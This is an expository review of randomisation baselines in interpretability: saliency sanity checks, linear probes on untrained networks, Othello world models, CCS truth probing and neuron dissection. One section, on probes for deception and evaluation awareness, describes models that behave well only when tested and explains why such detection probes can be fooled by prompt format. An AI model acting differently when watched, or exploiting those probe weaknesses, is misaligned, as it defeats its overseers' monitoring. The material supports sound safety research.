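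Guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018, passed in their examples. Both it and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label. With the photographs, a random network's map covered both halves of the image, while the trained network's map covered only the relevant half.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation's maps never depend on the network. It doesn't answer the narrower criticism, because Yona and Greenfeld did not reset only the upper layers, the case in which the method had failed. Their result also fits the theory that the maps are partial copies of the input, since training on the new task can make the filters discard the baboon. A harder test would use one network that recognises both objects and produce a separate map for each. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test may be too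 weak to help anyone choose between them.

### Why noise gets the best score

Because the test rewards change, a method can pass without using the network at all. One that gives every pixel a new random score each time passes because its maps are completely different before and after the reset. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that this flaw also affects the ranking of real methods.

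SSIM compares two maps patch by patch. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean scores in a patch of each map, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and c and d small constants, then

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

The first factor compares average brightness and the second compares patterns. If the covariance is not negative, the second factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for independent noise. For two patches with equal means, variances of 0.04 and d = 0.0009, moderately similar patterns with a covariance of 0.02 give an SSIM of 0.0409/0.0809, or about 0.51. If one patch is noise, SSIM is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01, which counts as nearly perfect sensitivity to the weights.

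Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalised maps. These results matter for the plain gradient because gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate from one input to the next in ways that resemble noise. The test therefore cannot distinguish a map that followed the change in the weights from one that was noisy to begin with, since both can have low similarity scores.

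Other measures can produce the opposite error. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier that produces its own map of important patches. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between old and new maps was negative, and the overlap between their top tenth of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet their cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are smooth and positive. For example, the maps (1.2, 1, 1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1, 1, 1.2) put the patches in reverse order, but their cosine similarity is 0.96.

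### What survives when the upper layers are random

Binder and colleagues also question whether a good map should change completely when researchers reset weights from the output end. The partly randomised network can be written as g(φ(x), θ), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the upper part with random weights θ. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever the value of θ. A faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the reset, which makes the two maps similar.

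They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the network intact up to layer 12 and drawing five sets of random weights for the layers above it. In a golf photograph, maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) still highlighted the ball, the hole and the flagstick, but not the grass. A map of layer 12's activations already showed much the same pattern.

Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, and a random unit adds up both with weights drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. If the large group contributes a positive amount, the chance that the small group contributes at least as much is at most

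P = 1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

So the regions that most strongly activate the last intact layer will usually dominate the output, even though the random network's answer is wrong. The theorem covers only a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on experiments for whole networks.

Some architectures, such as ResNet-34, preserve even more because they have skip connections, which copy activations past a group of layers and add them back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Locally, such a network behaves roughly like A(x; θ) + B(x), where only A depends on the random weights. If B supplies most of the output, a faithful map should hardly change, and a method could improve its test result only by becoming less accurate.

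The ResNet example is a good objection to resetting one layer at a time, but a weaker one to the main 2018 test, which started with the output layer and accumulated resets. Hedström and colleagues later found that the ImageNet accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to chance after the first reset, whether the resets began at the input or output layer. However, the argument about irrelevant pixels also applies to the main test. It explains why some similarity is legitimate, but not how much.

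### The conflict with occlusion tests

Occlusion tests keep the network fixed and change the image instead. Researchers cover the regions that a map marks as most important and see how far the class score falls. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred patches, one after another, in 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 as classifiers. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

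Binder and colleagues distrust the randomisation ranking because of this conflict. They argue that a network with random upper layers is unlike any that people deploy, whereas an occlusion test is run on the trained network itself. They acknowledge that blurring patches also creates unrealistic images, and that the result depends on how the researcher covers a region.

Zheng and colleagues attribute both results to the methods' tendency to produce maps that resemble the input information the network uses. Covering the prominent parts of the only object in a photograph will usually lower the class score, even if the map would have looked the same for another class. A method can therefore do well on occlusion tests while ignoring the class. The comparison also included no edge detector or other map that ignores the network, so it does not show how much of the advantage comes from finding the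 object. The evidence supports using guided backpropagation only to locate regions that affect the output.

### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps from 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also resets the layers starting from the input end, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that no trained lower layers feed the random upper ones.

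Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse but hardly changed the results for guided backpropagation and one version of LRP, as we would expect if noise had been helping the gradient methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only part of the 2018 ranking.

The order of the resets made a clearer difference. Every method's saliency maps changed more when the team reset the layers starting from the input end, including those from guided backpropagation and the version of LRP that had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

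The efficient version of the test compares the original network only with a fully random one, and it abandons pairwise similarity. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy, q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained. A faithful method should produce a more disordered map for a random network, so q should be positive. For instance, if 90% of pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, it rises to 1.39, and q is about 3.3. A map that was evenly spread from the start has nowhere to go, so q is zero.

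This mostly prevents noisy maps from scoring well just because they are noisy. Hedström and colleagues included purely random maps among the methods, and these ranked lower on the efficient test than on the original one. In some settings, however, GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below the random maps. The efficient test also placed guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order.

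Entropy has its own limitation, because it depends on how many pixels have each score and not on where those pixels are. If randomisation moved the highlighted region from the dog to the sofa without changing the spread of scores, q would be zero even though the map now highlighted a different object. A researcher who cares about location would still need to compare the maps directly.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by measuring how stable each one was under small disturbances and how strongly it reacted to large ones. They combined the results into a reliability score from 0 to 1. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the efficient test came first nine times and the smooth test seven times. The original never came first, but many of the margins were smaller than the variation between runs. None of the three scored above 0.74.

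### Which verdicts survive

Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues all accept that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. The dispute is over how much the explanation must change when the network is randomised, and nobody has found a general threshold. Binder and colleagues would use the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, passes by that standard. But the standard is very weak, and it would not satisfy someone who wants to find a fault in the upper layers of a classifier.

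The claim that guided backpropagation is completely independent of the model no longer holds, and the method can no longer be firmly ranked below the gradient. But its output still changes little when the model's upper layers are randomised, and a theory explains why. This is enough to rule out using it to explain why a model chose one class over another, unless other evidence shows that it can do so.

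The gradient still passes, but its low similarity scores are weaker evidence than they seemed, because noise would produce them too. GradCAM's pass is also less certain than its reputation suggests. In the 2018 study's SSIM results for Inception v3, its maps before and after randomisation were among the most similar, about as similar as those of guided backpropagation, so it must have passed on the other measures and on visual inspection. For integrated gradients, the signed scores depend on the weights, but the unsigned maps can be misleading, which is close to what the full 2018 study reported.

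Researchers still use the test, but often claim less for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, treats the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient and still cites the failure of guided backpropagation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's published shortcomings and uses it only as a "complementary diagnostic tool" for its new saliency methods. The paper resets only the last three layers of VGG-16, which leaves intact all the convolutional layers that determine which parts of the image reach the classifier.

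## Probes trained on untrained language models

In 2018, the year of the saliency study, researchers who study language were also comparing trained networks with random ones. They used probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Probes are scored on examples with known answers, so the comparison doesn't depend on judging whether two images look alike. The scores are still easy to misread, because a probe can do well for reasons unrelated to what the language model learned.

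### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through a language model and saves the activation h that each one produces at a chosen layer. The language model's own weights stay fixed. If there are two possible labels, a linear probe computes

s = w · h + b

and picks the first label if s is positive and the second if it is negative. Training adjusts w and b to make the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) as small as possible, where y is +1 for the first label and −1 for the second. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage by language models, trains its linear probes with this loss. A score of 2 costs 0.13 if the label is +1 and 2.13 if it is −1, so confident mistakes are expensive. With more than two labels, the probe computes a score for each and picks the highest. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples that the probe has not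 seen. Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also find patterns that no weighted sum would capture.

A probe that tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech might get 97% right, but that figure does not show how much the input, the probe and the language model each contributed. Much of the accuracy may come from the input, since most words nearly always have the same tag. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave each word its most frequent tag and were right 89.9% of the time. Some of the accuracy may come from the probe, which can learn the tags itself from tens of thousands of labelled sentences if the activations identify the words. The rest may come from the language model, whose activations may encode that "run" is a noun in "a long run".

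### Random encoders

*What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) tested sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. Some were trained to translate or do another task, and others had random weights. The main architecture was a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions while updating a running summary. The paper used an MLP probe on ten tasks. The results for five of them, in percent correct, include a baseline that averages a sentence's word embeddings.

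| Task | Most common answer | Average of word embeddings | Untrained BiLSTM | BiLSTM trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Which listed word the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Original sentence or one with a swapped word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

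Training the encoder added ten points for sentence structure but almost nothing for tense, and it made individual words much harder to recover. The untrained encoders still received pretrained word embeddings, which already reflect tense and number. *No Training Required* (2019) likewise found random encoders most competitive on tasks that mainly require detecting certain words.

The swapped-word result is harder to explain, since the average of the embeddings barely beat guessing. The paper suggests that something in the architecture helps, but doesn't identify it. On a sample that people also judged, the untrained network labelled 83% of sentences as altered, although only about half were. It correctly flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you", in which "reunite" had replaced "undermine", even though the sentence makes sense and people accepted it. The probe was probably using some cue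 other than meaning, so the trained encoder's 73.2% is not evidence that it learned to notice odd words from translation.

Zhang and Bowman used a stricter null model, in which the word embeddings were random too. When trained on all the labelled data, an MLP probe on this untrained network tagged 93.7% of words correctly, against 97.0% for the best trained network. Random embeddings still distinguish words because random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each word has practically its own direction. With 500 dimensions, the cosine between two such vectors is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. The untrained network mixes the vectors of neighbouring words, and the probe can memorise which combinations go with which tags.

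Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation in two ways. First, they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, which leaves far fewer combinations to memorise. Accuracy fell to 74.5% on the untrained network, below the 81.8% from giving each word its most frequent tag, but only to 94.8% on the best trained network. Second, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and these were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. Training had evidently made grammar easier for probes to recover and exact words harder. The trained network's margin in the tagging test was 3 points with all the labelled data and 20 points with 1% of it, so a small margin with plenty of data does not show that the model learned little.

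### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and randomised the labels instead. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives every distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for example. No language model could have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

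selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from BiLSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Cutting it to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

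Random labels also help to interpret comparisons with random networks. Hewitt and Liang built a null model that kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but had an untrained BiLSTM on top. With an MLP probe, part-of-speech tagging accuracy was 97.1% for the null model and 97.0% for ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gave no sign that the second layer had added anything. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random labels, was 1.6 for the null model and 8.8 for the second layer. Individual words were harder to recognise in the second layer, but the probe still found the right tags. On a task that relies more on context, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a simple probe scored 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the null model.

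Selectivity does not completely isolate the probe's contribution. The same linear probe's control-task accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy, was 75.7% with the random BiLSTM, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found that control accuracy depends on the network, although in that study it dropped on a random model. The control therefore partly measures how easily a probe can recognise words in the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too trivial to resemble language. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word in the training data.

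Some researchers instead shuffle the labels among the examples, which is a much weaker control than probing an untrained model. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models sorted prompts into three classes with accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91. After shuffling, the average accuracy was 0.332, which is chance for three classes. This result is almost guaranteed, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new examples. Shuffling can expose a leak between training and test data, but a random network probed with the real labels might still match the trained one.

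### BERT and Pythia against their random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* follows its example of a random BERT by applying the full randomisation test to three probing tasks, with 100 random reinitialisations for each. The probes are linear. Tenfold cross-validation scores them by fitting the probe on nine tenths of the data, testing it on the remaining tenth and repeating this for each tenth.

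Both tests compared pretrained BERT with random copies that kept its architecture, and the team trained new probes on each copy with the same sentences and labels. For sentiment, the team averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the pretrained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. The pretrained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so this result doesn't show that the trained and random models are equal. For part-of-speech tags, tested on 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

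The third task comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, who tried to extract a map of the world from language models. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through each model and saved the activation at the last token of each name. Their linear probes predicted latitude and longitude by ridge regression, which minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations, Y the true coordinates and W the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average location. For Llama-2-70B, the largest model they tested, R² was 0.911.

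Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their probes might have learned the geography themselves instead of reading it from the model. If the model had only a separate direction for each country, a probe could map each direction to the coordinates of that country's centre and place every town there. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. Their error measure for a place is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is, so random predictions score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving the country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into coordinates.

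The random-network test used Pythia-160m, the smallest model in the study. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks, the layers that process them. Probes on the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null models. This is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the difference was small and spanned so many standard deviations only because the random copies varied so little.

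So a probe could get about half of a perfect score before the model had processed the names, perhaps because names from the same region share word fragments. However, the random-network test averaged over all the tokens in a name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used only the last. At the embedding stage, their probe on "Caspian Sea" had access only to the end of the name. Later layers bring in the rest through attention, which passes information between tokens, and even random attention does some of this. Part of the improvement they found over the first half of the layers may therefore not depend on learned geography. A weak result for a small Pythia model also does not explain why Llama-2-70B reached 0.911.

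When a trained model fails to beat the null, the Dead Salmons paper does not conclude that the information is absent, because part-of-speech tags are largely readable from the token embeddings and remain so after random layers. It suggests, as a useful contrast, testing a property that no linear probe could read from the tokens.

### A board that random networks cannot track

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, all made up of random legal moves. In this board game, placing a disc can flip lines of the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. The model never saw a board or the rules, but after training it predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

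The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The error rates on the seventh layer were as follows.

| Probe | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| MLP | 26.2% | 1.7% |

The untrained model beats the constant guess because its activations preserve some information about the moves, and a square stays occupied once someone has played there. But to predict a disc's colour, a probe must account for every flip since the disc was placed. The MLP could not do this from the untrained model's activations, so its flexibility does not explain its success on the trained model.

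Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probe had failed because of its labels. The model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour (+1 for black, −1 for white) is then m × t, which a linear probe cannot compute from m and t. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

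Nanda and colleagues report about 35% accuracy for a linear probe on a randomly initialised model, well below the 61.8% from guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. The probe seems to have fitted badly, which would exaggerate the contrast with a trained model, so the comparison by Li and colleagues is the better guide to the effect of training.

Both teams also tested whether the model uses the board that the probes found. Nanda's team added the probe's directions to the activations to flip the colour of a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when the team left the activations unchanged. A random-network control could not have shown that the model uses the board, since a model may contain information that it never uses.

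### Random directions in truth probing

The probes so far needed labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that does not, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It turns each yes–no question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". A linear probe gives each a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂, and training minimises

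(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could always output 0.5. The probe was meant to find what the model treats as true, even on questions that people cannot answer.

A 2023 replication measured the accuracy of the random directions from which CCS starts, before any probe training. On some of the easier datasets, they averaged 75%. CCS did better, but its advantage over 75% is much smaller than its advantage over the 50% expected by chance. This baseline keeps the trained language model and randomises only the probe's direction, so it tests how much the search for a direction adds.

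Part of the 75% accuracy comes from the scoring. The CCS loss is the same if every answer is reversed, so researchers use the test labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". A direction that is right 30% of the time therefore counts as 70% accurate. If random directions had accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this rule alone would raise their average from 50% to 75%. But such a wide spread requires true and false answers to be far apart in the activations already. That separation is likely in UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, which gave the best results.

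The replication also trained further CCS probes, each using a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first probe reached 92% accuracy, the second reached 91%, and accuracy had fallen only slightly after 20 probes. An accurate direction is therefore not necessarily the one that represents the model's beliefs, if the model has any.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) goes further and argues that CCS tends to find whatever feature is most prominent, whether or not it relates to knowledge. The loss allows this because a probe that answers "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to every other question gives p₁ and p₂ values of 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, which makes its loss zero.

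### Probes for deception and awareness of tests

Researchers now hope to use probes to detect when a language model is lying or has recognised that it is being tested. Recognising a test, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would make the test results useless. Several studies of such probes ran randomised controls, mostly with random directions.

These studies report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random directions drawn to match their statistics, and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, while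 trained probes reached 0.7 or more.

Random directions would have an average AUROC of 0.5 even if the two kinds of prompt were extremely easy to tell apart. If a direction has an AUROC of 0.6, the opposite direction has 0.4, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. The informative part of the result is that the individual runs also stayed close to 0.5.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran a more demanding control on a common type of evaluation-awareness probe. The probe's direction is the average difference between paired activations, such as those for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether this is a test. Its published score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Noël kept the pairs but reversed a random selection of them:

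d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ randomly +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in a pair. The random signs remove the meaning from the control direction, but choosing the best layer and ignoring the direction's sign can still raise its score. Across four models and two prompt formats, the control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, they averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other, compared with a published score of 0.190. No model beat the control by two standard deviations with both formats.

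This seems to contradict the clean result in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, but the two controls use different scoring rules and test prompts. Noël got similar results by replacing the reversed pairs with random vectors, so the scoring rule probably matters more than the kind of random direction.

The test prompts are a separate problem because a classifier can tell them apart without a language model. Using only which words each prompt contained, it separated Noël's test set with an AUROC of 0.993. The "testing" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" prompts were real user requests. Noël concludes that a probe's high score on these prompts is poor evidence that a model represents being in a test, but does not conclude that models lack such a representation.

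Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format of a probe's input. The probe, trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, classified 94.5% of the chats as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format. Training a new probe on both formats for both classes reduced this error to 7.2%. The new probe also correctly classified every conversational "test" prompt, but those prompts all came from one dialogue dataset that was also in its training data, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset.

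All of these controls use the trained language model. Probing an untrained copy would show how much of the separation doesn't depend on training. Words alone give 0.993, and random encoders preserve words well, so a probe on an untrained model would probably do well on Noël's prompts too.

Work on deception has relied more on other checks. *Caught in the Act* (2025) lists two for its probes on six models. The first repeatedly removes the direction a probe has found and trains a new probe, to count the directions that carry the signal. The second uses gradients to show which information contributes to the classification. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception on models playing characters who hold false beliefs. It identifies the training data as the biggest difference between the probes and argues that several so-called deception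 probes are in effect lie detectors.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a fault in truth probes that comparison with a random network would not reveal. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on cases where the instructions call for the true answer, the labels for "true" and "what the instructions call for" are identical. The probe could therefore outperform a probe trained on any random copy of the model in these cases and still be detecting the instructed answer rather than the truth. In deceptive cases the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to one. A probe that scores 0.3 for truth scores 0.7 for the instructed answer.

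## Single neurons and concept directions compared with random directions

A probe starts from a property and searches the activations for it. Many researchers instead start with one neuron, a single entry in a layer's activation, and ask what it responds to. The most common method, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), is to collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what they share. Researchers can take these inputs from an existing collection or generate images with an optimiser. If the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron all show table lamps, they call it a lamp detector.

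Any direction in the layer can be displayed by its strongest inputs, just as a neuron can. Let φ(x) be the activation for input x. Neuron i then has the value φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Replacing eᵢ with another vector v of length one gives φ(x) · v, a weighted sum of all the neurons' values. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats both neurons and directions as "units" that each return a single number for an input.

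An easy control is to draw the direction v at random and produce the same display. This tests whether individual neurons are more interpretable than random directions in the same layer. It can't show whether training mattered, because the network stays trained, as in the comparisons of truth probes with random directions.

### Judging by eye and counting detectors

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions in a layer's activation space. For a network trained on MNIST digits, they used images it had not seen in training. The top images for a single neuron shared visible features, such as a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for random directions also had features in common, with one row almost entirely 5s and another almost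 entirely 2s. Photographs selected in the same way for AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, also looked meaningful for both neurons and random directions. The team concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole. They based this on example rows and did not count how many neurons or random directions produced a coherent one.

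In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced a viewer's judgement of what each unit detects with a count. Each unit in a convolutional layer is one filter, and its output is a feature map. The researchers assembled a set of images in which people had labelled the pixels with concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and whole scenes.

1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
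2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the region M above the threshold.
3. Compare M with the region L that carries a given label, using the intersection over union, which is the area that M and L share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. Repeat this for 1,197 concepts, and call the unit a detector of the best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

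The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. In an invented example, M covers 0.5% of all pixels, lamps cover 1% and the two overlap on 0.1%. The score is 0.1 / (0.5 + 1 − 0.1), or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though four fifths of the pixels in M are not part of a lamp. But if M were placed at random, the expected overlap would be 0.005% and the score about 0.003, so the match is still far better than chance.

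A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts its units detect. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and multiplied their activations by a random rotation matrix Q. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with a typical weight of 1/√256, or about 0.06. If only one old unit detected lamps, the rotation spreads its signal thinly across all the new units.

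The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the angle grew. If concepts lay in most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had proposed, rotation should have swapped one set of concepts for another and left the number of detectors about the same.

A rotation loses no information. If the later layers compute g from the original activation f(x), a network that first undoes the rotation computes

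g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x))

and gives exactly the same answers. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also retrained the upper layers on top of the rotated layer without undoing anything. The new network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% for one retrained on the unrotated layer. Ten further rotations reduced the number of detectors in both a places network and an ImageNet network. So a layer can become much harder to read, unit by unit, while remaining equally useful to the network.

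### Why the two methods disagreed

The images that score highest along a random direction can look coherent partly because a network that classifies digits tends to group images of the same digit together in activation space. Along almost any direction, one of these clusters extends furthest, so the ten highest-scoring images out of 10,000 will mostly come from it. Coherent top images therefore show that the layer separates digits, which is true whichever direction the researcher picks.

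The viewer also chooses the concept after seeing the images. Szegedy and colleagues describe one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", and they describe one of the neurons in much the same way. Almost any set of digits would fit some description of that kind. Bau and colleagues fixed their list of concepts in advance and required each unit to pick out the right pixels across the whole dataset, which gives a random direction far fewer ways to match a concept.

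Counting concepts also has weaknesses. A unit that responds to something missing from the list scores badly even if its meaning is clear. Ten units that all detect lamps count as one concept, so the 80% drop is in the number of distinct concepts, not the share of units that make sense. The automatic labels are also imperfect. For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels as descriptions of the top images, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

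The two results conflict less than their conclusions. After the rotation, about a fifth as many concepts had a matching direction, so some random directions match a concept, and a few well-chosen rows of images could come from those. But the count contradicts the 2013 claim that neurons have no advantage over random directions, at least for this layer and these concepts.

Beating random directions is a modest achievement, because neurons can do so and still be worse than directions chosen from the data. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations captured less of what the network does, and people found them harder to understand.

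### One neuron, several meanings

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on which dataset a researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple concept, but those from another dataset seemed to share a different one. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that covers the experiment, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

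Suppose, for example, that a neuron's value is the sum of two quantities, one high for sentences with dates and the other for sentences with song titles. In an encyclopaedia with many dates and few songs, the sentences with the highest values will all contain dates. In a collection of music reviews, they will contain song titles. Both results are accurate, but either one would lead a researcher to describe the neuron wrongly.

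The survey reports that sentences clustered by dataset in BERT's activation space, and that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. Searching one dataset therefore covers only one part of the space. Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets, so some labels are still useful despite the illusion.

Comparing a neuron with random directions would not catch this error, because the neuron could produce more coherent rows than random directions in every dataset and still mean something different in each. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing a proposed meaning on several datasets.

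### Images that no camera took

Feature visualisation avoids the choice of dataset by generating an image, with an optimiser adjusting the pixels until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. But the image may look unlike the network's usual inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) built "fooling circuits" into image classifiers to test whether these visualisations can mislead. A modified network kept its original accuracy on ImageNet, while the visualisations of its units became arbitrary images, including the Mona Lisa.

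This reverses the 2018 saliency test, in which some explanations hardly changed after researchers destroyed what the network had learned. Here, the explanation changed completely while the network's performance on photographs stayed the same. This is possible because the optimiser works with images unlike photographs, and a network's response to those images can change without affecting its response to photographs.

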